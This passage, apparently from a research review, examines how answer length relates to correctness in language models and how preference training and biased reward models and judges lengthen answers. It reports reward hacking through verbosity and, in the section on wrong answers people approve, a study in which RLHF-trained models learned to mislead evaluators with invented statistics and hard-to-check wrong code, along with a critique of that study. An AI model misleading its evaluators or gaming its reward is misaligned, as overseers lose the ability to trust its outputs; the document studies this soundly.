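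Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty for four of the models and found that it rose with response length. They suggest that when no informative word has a high probability, the model starts with something safer, such as repeating the question, and then takes more words to finish the sentence.

These results count against length as a sign of knowledge, but they compare answers of three tokens with answers of four or more, from models told to be brief. They don't show whether a 300-word chatbot answer is right more or less often than a 100-word one. Much of the length of ordinary answers may have little to do with uncertainty. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts, such as one asking for the capital of Australia, that needed only a word, a line of code or a brief request for clarification. The median amount of unnecessary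 text varied about tenfold between models. A reader who switches between chatbots will therefore see large differences in length that reflect how wordy each model usually is, even on questions that all of them can answer.

### Reasoning traces

Models that reason step by step tend to write more when they are wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, measured this on the first 100 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They used a model trained by GRPO, a method that here rewarded correct and properly formatted answers. Its responses, including the working, averaged 212 tokens when they were right and 295 when they were wrong. The reference model already averaged 212 and 281, so the further training added little to the gap. Their two GRPO models got 81% and 89% of the full test right, which suggests that the average for wrong answers comes from only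 10 to 20 of the 100 responses.

Larger tests of more recent models show the same pattern. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) evaluated 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on medical tasks. They compared response lengths for some of these models and found that reasoning models of all sizes and from different developers typically wrote more on questions they got wrong. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that the ten best models on a set of chemistry tasks wrote much longer responses when they failed. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests models on what people in a story believe, most of DeepSeek-R1's errors on one benchmark came in responses of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

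But the strength of the relation depends on the model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models attempt 150 competition mathematics problems three times each. They then sorted each model's 450 responses by length into tenths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in four of these tenths, with the average number of words in brackets.

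| Model | Shortest tenth | Fifth tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% (141) | 84% (403) | 62% (2,580) | 44% (4,525) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% (188) | 87% (1,006) | 51% (3,147) | 24% (4,727) |
| QwQ-32B | 84% (538) | 80% (1,173) | 67% (3,613) | 73% (7,074) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% (483) | 76% (2,043) | 69% (4,961) | 84% (8,898) |

Unusually long responses from DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller offshoot were clearly more likely to be wrong. Length was a much weaker sign of error for QwQ and Qwen3. Each cell represents only 45 responses, so differences of about ten points could be due to chance. The researchers report a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, which may have cut off some of the longest responses before they reached an answer. That would exaggerate the drop in accuracy. However, an average of 8,898 words would not fit within that limit,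 so either the limit or the lengths are probably misreported.

To use trace length well, a reader would need to know how long the model's traces usually are. In these results, 2,000 words is average for Qwen3 but long for DeepSeek-R1. A reader who trusted longer traces more would often be most confident when the answer was least likely to be right. No experiment covered so far has varied trace length to see whether readers do this. When a chatbot shows only a summary of its reasoning, readers can't see the full length.

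### Hard questions or harmful text

Wrong answers could be longer because hard questions lead to both more writing and more mistakes, or because the additional text itself causes mistakes. Averages across different questions can't separate these explanations. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 100 tokens each and gets 90 right, and answers 100 hard questions in 300 tokens each and gets 30 right. Its correct answers average 150 tokens and its wrong answers average 275, even though length makes no difference to accuracy on any one question.

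The gaps in *R²PO*, *Medmarks* and Zhang and colleagues' study all come from comparisons across questions. Separate evidence from Warner and colleagues supports question difficulty as the cause. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a setting for reasoning effort, and higher effort produced longer reasoning and better scores on almost all of the datasets. Yet the same models wrote more on questions they got wrong. Longer reasoning can therefore improve a model's overall scores even though its longer responses are more likely to be wrong.

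Researchers can remove the effect of question difficulty by comparing a model's many answers to the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collecting 16 reasoning traces per question from ten reasoning models on 300 mathematics problems and 198 science questions. They subtracted each question's average length and accuracy before testing whether the two were related. For most models, the shorter traces for a question were more often correct. This relation was most consistent on hard mathematics problems, while on easier ones some models occasionally did better with longer traces.

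Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, sampled 128 responses to each problem from two smaller models and also found that longer responses were less accurate, both across all problems and among responses to the same problem. When they read responses to the same problem, they found that the long ones typically contained an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong method. They then cut wrong responses short and had the model continue from what remained. For most of these responses, the model was substantially less likely to succeed when it continued from just the first 20% than when it started again.

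Even if longer answers to the same question are more often wrong, that doesn't prove that the extra text does harm. An early mistake could cause both the extra length and the wrong answer, and so could misleading information in the prompt. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) reports that a model in its thinking mode wrote much longer responses when the prompt included misleading information than when it included helpful or irrelevant information.

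Feng and colleagues edited reasoning traces to test whether failed branches, lines of reasoning that the model had tried and abandoned, lower accuracy. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B and used another model to find the failed branches. They cut each trace off after a failed branch and had the original model continue eight times, with the branch left in, removed or replaced by a summary. The table shows how often the model then reached the right answer.

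| Model and branch | Branch left in | Replaced by a summary | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points on the same problems, so text that a model has already written can make its later reasoning worse. This does not show that length itself is harmful, because the researchers removed only failed reasoning and did not compare this with removing an equally long stretch of sound reasoning. More text can also hurt when a question needs no working. According to Borisov and colleagues, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models problems whose answers were already in the question, and the models often introduced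 errors through needless calculations.

Developers could improve accuracy by shortening long traces if the extra text causes the errors, but not if long traces are wrong more often simply because the questions are harder. The cause matters less to readers, who usually see one response to each question, because length is a useful warning even if it only reflects the question's difficulty.

### Explanations written to fit an answer

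Most of the reader experiments described earlier used post-hoc explanations, for which the relation between length and accuracy is least clear. None of the studies covered here compares the length of the explanations models freely write for right and wrong answers. Results for reasoning traces may not apply to post-hoc explanations, because a model no longer has to search for an answer when it writes them.

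One hypothesis is that once a model has given an answer, it generates text that supports it. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own. If the text already contains answer C, a likely continuation is an argument for C, whether or not C is right. Explanations for right and wrong answers could then be equally long and detailed, and length would have no validity as a cue to correctness. Kim and colleagues' experiment showed that GPT-4o can argue convincingly for a wrong answer on request, but it didn't show how often a model argues for its own wrong answers instead of identifying them as wrong.

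A model might also commit to an answer early in its reasoning. Zhai and colleagues interrupted traces that had led to correct answers and forced the model to answer immediately. In six of eight combinations of model and dataset, the model answered correctly after only the first step in at least half of the cases, although the full traces averaged between 5 and 62 steps. This fits the idea that much of a trace comes after the model could already have answered. But the researchers did not test the models without any reasoning, so the models may have been able to answer some of the problems from the question alone. They also left out traces that led to wrong answers, which matter most for misleading explanations.

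*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, January 2025) examined how reasoning affects model confidence. Seven models answered more than 15,000 questions from the MMLU test twice, once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning made the models more accurate overall. It also increased the confidence of all seven, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

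Some of the increase could have come from models switching to better answers, so Fu and colleagues also looked at just the questions where a model chose the same option both times. Expected calibration error still rose for every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's own argument for an option makes that option a more likely next token, as the commitment hypothesis would predict.

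One of their examples fits this less well. A model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It described all four as symptoms, then correctly chose a slow heartbeat. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning, even though the reasoning contradicted its answer. Confidence may therefore rise after almost any reasoning, even reasoning that doesn't support the answer.

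The experiment measured token probabilities and involved no readers, so it does not show that people become more confident when they see the reasoning. Reasoning could still affect readers if a chatbot chose its wording based on the model's confidence, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation. If the developer measured that confidence after the reasoning and kept the same thresholds, the chatbot would say "I am sure" with more wrong answers.

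## How preference training makes answers longer

A chatbot may write long answers because people chose long answers during its preference training. Even if people choose the longer answer only slightly more often, training can make answers much longer.

### From choices to a reward for each word

Suppose a developer wants a model to give better answers to questions like the one about the colliding carts. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person, known as an annotator, picks the better one. After collecting thousands of such choices, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry formula. It converts the scores $R$ of two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a question $x$ into the probability that an annotator picks the first:

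$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)]}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 50 words longer and annotators choose it 55% of the time. To match this, the reward model must score the longer answer $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx0.20$ higher, or 0.004 per extra word. If the reward keeps growing at that rate, an answer with 200 extra words scores 0.80 higher, and the same formula predicts that annotators would choose it 69% of the time, though they may never have compared answers that differed so much in length.

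Extra length can also outweigh correctness. Suppose annotators choose a right answer over an equally long wrong one 65% of the time, because they often can't spot the mistake. Being right then adds $\ln(0.65/0.35)\approx0.62$ to an answer's score, as much as about 155 extra words, so a wrong answer 200 words longer than the right one scores higher. If annotators picked the right answer 95% of the time, it would take about 730 extra words to make up for being wrong. A small bias towards length therefore does more damage on questions that annotators can't check.

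### From the reward to longer answers

The developer then trains the answering model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it, the training maximises

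$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr]-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities differ. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this expression gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$$

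Suppose the model was equally likely to write either of two answers before training, and one scores 0.20 higher because it is 50 words longer. If $\lambda$ is 1, the fully trained model produces the longer of the two 55% of the time, the same rate at which annotators chose it. This rises to 88% if $\lambda$ is 0.1, and to more than 99% if $\lambda$ is 0.04, a value used in an experiment described below. A weak penalty can therefore make the model produce the longer answer almost every time, even when annotators only slightly preferred it. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so the shift would be smaller in practice.

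Wang and colleagues classify verbosity as a form of reward hacking, in which training raises a model's score without improving what the developers care about. They argue it arises because a single score can't capture everything people value in an answer, and because making an answer longer is easier than making it better.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best model to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

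$$R(x,y)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. The developer can therefore adjust the answering model directly until the preferences calculated from its probabilities with that formula match the annotators' choices. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, matching the 55% preference requires the ratio of the longer answer's probability to the shorter one's to become about 7.4 times as large. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the model again chooses the longer one 88% of the time. Borisov and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 that reported longer responses after DPO.

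### A reward based only on length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length. They trained versions of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions. Stack uses the upvotes on answers to technical questions. RLCD consists of conversations in which a model wrote a good response and a deliberately worse one.

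They first trained each model with PPO and an ordinary reward model. Then they replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens in an answer:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The score is highest when the answer has the target length $L$, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Model-based judges chose between each trained model's answers and the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

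| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, ordinary reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the ordinary one on all three datasets. The judges may have favoured longer answers, which would make both kinds of training look better than they were. But length can't be the only thing the judges responded to. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model produced answers averaging 141 tokens and no improvement, while training for length produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and a win rate of 56%.

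Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model explains this. Repetitive filler would be very unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty may push the trained model to lengthen its answers with description instead. When they removed the penalty, the length-only model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though its answers became longer. Training for length can therefore also improve content. The experiment calls into question how much the ordinary reward models had learned beyond length.

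Singhal and colleagues also compared answers of similar length from before and after ordinary training, grouping them into 20-token ranges. If training had improved the content, answers within a group should have scored higher afterwards. On WebGPT, such gains accounted for only 2% of the total increase in reward, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. The 2% is imprecise because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training, but the share was still only 15% with a stronger penalty that kept answers shorter. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

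The preferences in all three datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. In 61.5% of cases, that model picked the answer people had preferred. Balancing the training data so that length no longer predicted the choice reduced this to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward models for Stack and RLCD kept more of their accuracy after balancing, at 62% and 73%, so they had learned more than length.

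### What annotators and model judges choose

Paying people to choose between answers is expensive, so developers often have a language model choose instead. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative writing prompts, such as one for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one.

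The longer posts might have been better, so Saito and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with human ones in a public dataset of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who chose the longer response, but much less often with those who chose the shorter one. The researchers' measure of this imbalance, which is zero when agreement is equal in both cases, was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5.

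A judge without any length bias could produce a similar imbalance. Suppose that the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, that people choose the worse response 20% of the time, and that the judge never errs. The judge would then agree with people 90% of the time when they chose the longer response but only 63% of the time when they chose the shorter one, because a larger share of those choices would be mistakes. The gap of 0.27 is not far below the value for GPT-4, so the measure may overstate the bias.

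Tests with padding avoid this problem because the extra words add no information. Saito and colleagues describe a test in which Zheng and colleagues lengthened lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude preferred the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. But according to Borisov and colleagues, Chiang and Lee found in 2024 that GPT-4 as a judge systematically preferred long answers, even when only the short answer was right.

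*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges. Most favoured longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Both Claude and GPT-4o marked down responses that contained filler. All five judges, however, chose a complete response over a truncated version of it at least 88% of the time. So a judge can penalise padding and still prefer a longer answer that contains more content.

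*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how human annotators judged responses generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive responses, and assertiveness affected the errors they reported. Their overall preferences also gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistencies. In the example with 155 extra words, this would reduce the reward for being right, so fewer extra words would outweigh it. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that preference training makes responses more assertive.

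People don't reliably trust the better of two answers, either. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of responses to 30 queries. A model wrote the better response in each pair from relevant documents that covered the topic well, and the weaker one from documents that covered only one aspect or from no documents at all. Participants trusted the better response more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. In the rest, they trusted the weaker one more or both equally. The number rose to 165 when the researchers added notes disclosing, for example, that a response had no traceable source.

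Participants' comments suggest that many trusted the weaker response when it seemed clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Specific examples also increased their trust, whether or not the examples were factual. Łajewska and Balog do not report how often participants gave each reason, and they did not vary length. Six of the 21 participants supplied 60% of the judgments, so the numbers depend heavily on a few people. If annotators choose between answers for similar reasons, a reward model will learn to reward detail regardless of its accuracy.

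### Newer reward models

Some developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length bias remains in five openly available reward models. One dates from 2023 and builds on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. The other four are newer and rank at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

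The researchers collected a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a right answer (171 words on average) to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then had a language model rewrite the right answers "in a much more verbose way", which raised their average length to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often before and after the rewrite. The table shows how often each model scored the right answer higher. Its last column gives the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt in a separate test with general requests.

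| Reward model | Concise right answer scored above wrong | Verbose right answer scored above wrong | Correlation with length, general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.13 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish concise right answers from wrong ones, but it usually scored the right answer higher when that answer was much longer. The four newer models did worse when the right answer was verbose. AllenAI's model scored the wrong answer at least as high as the verbose right one in about 44% of cases. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to developers curating training data against verbosity, and conclude that the correction went too far.

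Part of the drop could come from mistakes introduced by the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the verbose versions. A rambling solution to a simple problem is also a worse answer in some respects, although that wouldn't justify ranking it below a wrong one. The test didn't measure how these reward models treat long wrong answers, because all the wrong answers were short. A model that penalises verbosity might reject long wrong answers more often.

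For general requests, however, three of the four newer models still gave slightly higher scores to longer responses, so a correction that goes too far on mathematics may not go far enough elsewhere. These correlations are small, but a weak penalty in training can magnify a small difference in reward. The correlations may also reflect quality, since a longer response to an open request can be more useful. Borisov and colleagues cite an analysis by Hu and colleagues that found longer responses win comparisons mainly because they contain more information.

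All five reward models were also biased against expressions of doubt. On average, they scored a right answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was added to the right answer. The hedged answers were longer, so a preference for length can't explain this. Training with these reward models would discourage a chatbot from admitting uncertainty, even though such wording helped readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study when it matched the model's confidence.

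Fein and colleagues tested only reward models and did not measure how training with them changes a chatbot. Companies may use quite different reward models for their products, so researchers also need to look at the answers those products give.

### How much recent models over-write

Borisov and colleagues' short-answer prompts make up a benchmark called YapBench, which measures how many characters longer a response is than the shortest adequate answer. The table gives the median excess for six of the models on each kind of prompt, including unclear messages such as "42". The last column averages the three medians.

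| Model | Factual questions | One line of code | Unclear messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 21 | 190 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51 | 23 | 218 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 87 | 257 | 335 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 | 442 | 284 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 303 | 741 | 235 | 426 |

On factual questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 typically added fewer than ten words to the shortest sufficient answer, while DeepSeek V3.2 added about fifty. Much of the extra text is accurate information the user didn't ask for. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only its name, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also described its size.

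GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, had the lowest average of all the models. OpenAI used preference training for the early versions of ChatGPT, so the method doesn't inevitably produce long answers to simple questions. Borisov and colleagues also report a slight upward trend among the 57 models with a known release date, but the correlation of 0.21 would account for only about 4% of the variation between models and could easily be due to chance ($p\approx0.12$).

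These figures cover models available by the end of 2025. The researchers tested the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat product normally adds, so a product may give shorter or longer answers than the same model did in the test. The test also used simple prompts, so it provides little evidence of how much a model writes when a question calls for an explanation, as the questions in most of the reader experiments did.

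Measurements on harder questions show faster growth. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Reasoning models now write about eight times as much as the others. According to figures that DatologyAI attributes to OpenAI, users who raise the company's reasoning-effort setting from medium, the default, to high get 1.6 times as much output.

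Much of a reasoning model's output is its trace, which readers may not see in full. The growth in output length also likely has causes other than preference training. Developers train many reasoning models with programs that check whether the final answer is right. These checks don't reward length itself, but a model may still learn to write more if the extra working leads to more right answers.

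DatologyAI's own results suggest that good performance doesn't always require long output. The company trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, using data it had selected partly for concise answers. The model averaged about 30 tokens per response and got 69.1% right across 20 tests. Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model of the same size, averaged 1,284 tokens and got 70.4% right.

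## Whether training and readers' length bias reinforce each other

If people favour long answers, and training on their choices makes answers longer, the two might seem bound to push each other upwards without limit. That conclusion runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

- Inheritance: a model picks up the length bias in its preference data, and its answers grow by a limited amount.
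- Accumulation: developers train one model after another, each starting from the last, and the same bias adds length every time.
- Self-reinforcement: longer answers strengthen the bias that rewards them, for instance because people who get used to long answers come to expect them.

Only self-reinforcement is strictly a feedback loop, because under inheritance and accumulation the bias affects length but length doesn't affect the bias. The evidence on reward models supports inheritance, at least for some models and datasets. Accumulation and self-reinforcement are claims about change over time, so testing them requires more than one round of training.

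### How far one round of training moves length

Suppose that the lengths of a model's answers follow a normal curve with standard deviation $s$, and that the reward rises by $b$ for each extra token. As before, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training raises the average length by $d$ tokens and leaves the spread unchanged, the reward rises by $bd$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ between two normal curves of equal spread is $d^2/2s^2$, so the net gain is

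$$bd-\frac{\lambda d^2}{2s^2}\qquad\text{which is largest when}\qquad d=\frac{b\,s^2}{\lambda}$$

The reward grows in proportion to $d$ but the penalty grows with its square, so answers eventually stop getting longer. If $s=100$, $b=0.002$ and $\lambda=0.1$, an answer with 100 extra tokens scores 0.2 higher, which corresponds to annotators choosing it 55% of the time. The average length rises by $0.002\times100^2/0.1=200$ tokens.

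Once the average answer length has risen by 200 tokens, training for longer against the same starting model doesn't increase it further. But if the developer starts another round from the new model, the penalty resets to zero and the average rises by another 200. Five such rounds add 1,000 tokens, the same as one round with a weaker penalty ($\lambda$ at 0.02 instead of 0.1).

Growth speeds up if the bias $b$ or the spread $s$ increases. The table shows the total extra tokens after each round under four assumptions.

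| Assumption | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and spread stay fixed | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Every 200 extra tokens raise the bias by 20% of its first value | 200 | 440 | 728 | 1,074 | 1,488 |
| The spread grows by 10% a round | 200 | 442 | 735 | 1,089 | 1,518 |
| Every 200 extra tokens lower the bias by 20% of its first value | 200 | 360 | 488 | 590 | 672 |

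Training and readers' length bias reinforce each other only if the bias gets stronger as answers get longer. But answer length would grow in almost the same way if readers' preferences stayed fixed and the spread of answer lengths increased, which could happen simply because longer answers vary more in length. Accelerating growth is therefore poor evidence of a feedback loop. To find one, researchers would have to measure the bias itself by showing people or judges the same pairs of answers at different times.

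If the bias weakens as answers get longer, growth levels off, here at 1,000 extra tokens. But growth could continue if readers prefer answers somewhat longer than they are used to. As answers grew, readers would get used to the new length and still prefer longer ones, so the bias would persist. Answers would then keep growing at a steady pace, without speeding up.

### Evidence of change over successive models

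Epoch AI estimated that the average output length of ordinary models grew 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-token average becomes 220 after one year and 484 after two, which is faster than the linear growth that a fixed bias and spread would produce. But these estimates compare different companies' models, not successive training rounds of one model, and developers changed much else over the same period. The weak upward trend that Borisov and colleagues found on short-answer prompts could easily be due to chance.

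Model judges could also make length bias reinforce itself. A developer may train a new judge on an older judge's choices, or build it from a chatbot that preference training has already made wordy. If the new judge has the same bias as the old one, answers grow longer at a steady rate. A feedback loop would require each judge to favour length more strongly than the last. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that models and their evaluators adapt to each other during training and often stabilise shared blind spots instead of removing them. A stable blind spot would produce steady growth rather than a feedback loop, since the bias stays the same.

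The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested marked down verbose answers, at least in mathematics, which is evidence against a self-reinforcing bias. If the models did so because developers had curated the training data, then longer answers led developers to weaken the bias.

The reader experiments described earlier did not track people over months of chatbot use, so they can't show whether that use changes how long people like answers to be. Maehigashi and Yamada's participants were no more likely to accept a recommendation when its explanation was 1,000 characters long than when it was 100. That suggests the bias weakens at greater lengths, but those participants had not spent weeks reading long explanations.

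An experimenter could randomly assign people to a chatbot that writes either long or short answers and, a few weeks later, have both groups choose between the same pairs of equally good answers. A change in length bias would be hard to detect. If the bias rose by 20%, the share of people choosing an answer with 100 extra tokens would rise from 55% to 56%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 40,000 independent choices per group. With pairs that differ by 400 tokens, the share would rise from 69% to 72%, and about 3,000 choices per group would be enough. As the table shows, a difference too small for most experiments to detect could still add almost 500 tokens over five rounds.

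### Wrong answers that people approve

Evaluators' mistakes could also create a loop. If preference training makes wrong answers more convincing, people will approve more of them, and a developer who trains on those approvals will reward whatever made the answers convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the first part of this. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of preference training that uses human choices and a reward model.)

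Wen and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. The reward came from either a reward model made for the task or a general one based on users' choices between chatbots. They trained a second model to write programs, rewarding it when a program passed the two simplest tests. They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

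| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often and accepted many more of the wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540).

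Length may have contributed to the results on questions, but Wen and colleagues did not test this. In one of their examples, the model wrongly claims that open-access journals would increase publishers' funds. Its argument grew from about 105 words before training to about 175 after, most of them in supposed quotations full of economic statistics that the model had made up. An evaluator who accepted the longer argument cited the statistics. Because the argument gained both words and supposed evidence, the example can't show which of them persuaded the evaluator. Wen and colleagues also report that arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after training, which doesn't require greater length. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

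A bias towards length probably did not cause the results on programs, because the reward depended only on two tests. After training, wrong programs had more complicated structures and fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Training can therefore make errors harder to find even when it does not reward length.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. A related problem is that Wen and colleagues list the question, the options and the argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. Without the passage, the reward model can't distinguish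 a real quotation from an invented one, so it may well reward invention.

Chandna and colleagues add that they do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports the idea that the reward matters, because training on whether outputs were correct improved accuracy and made the outputs mislead evaluators far less. But their study covers a single round of training, so even sound results would not have shown that errors that evaluators approve make the next round worse.

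### Stated confidence as a second bias

A model can also sound more certain without writing more. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models rate such answers higher. They took two copies of the same response and added a line to each stating a confidence score on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the response. Length can't explain this result, because the copies differed only in the confidence score.

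Leng and colleagues used such reward models to train two chatbots, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using ordinary PPO and starting from versions with no preference training. Accuracy generally improved, but the chatbots' stated confidence became less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

They then tried two corrections. One further trains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on responses that people chose and low stated confidence on responses that people rejected. On grade-school mathematics problems, this reduced one model's expected calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

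$$R'=R+2\,(R-\bar R)\,(q-0.5)$$

Here $R$ is the answer's score without its confidence statement, $\bar R$ is a running average of recent scores, and $q$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

Both corrections use people's preferences, directly or through the reward model, as a stand-in for correctness, and neither checks whether an answer is true. If a reward model overrates long answers and so scores a long wrong answer above average, the formula will reward a chatbot for being confident in it. The two biases could then add to each other, with length raising the score and the score raising the stated confidence. Leng and colleagues did not test this.

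### Forces that hold length back

Developers can penalize length in the reward. If training deducts $p$ for each token, the growth formula becomes $d=(b-p)s^2/\lambda$. Answers stop growing when the deduction equals the bias and get shorter when it exceeds the bias. Rankings, computing costs and users' complaints affect answer length only if they change how developers train models or which model they release.

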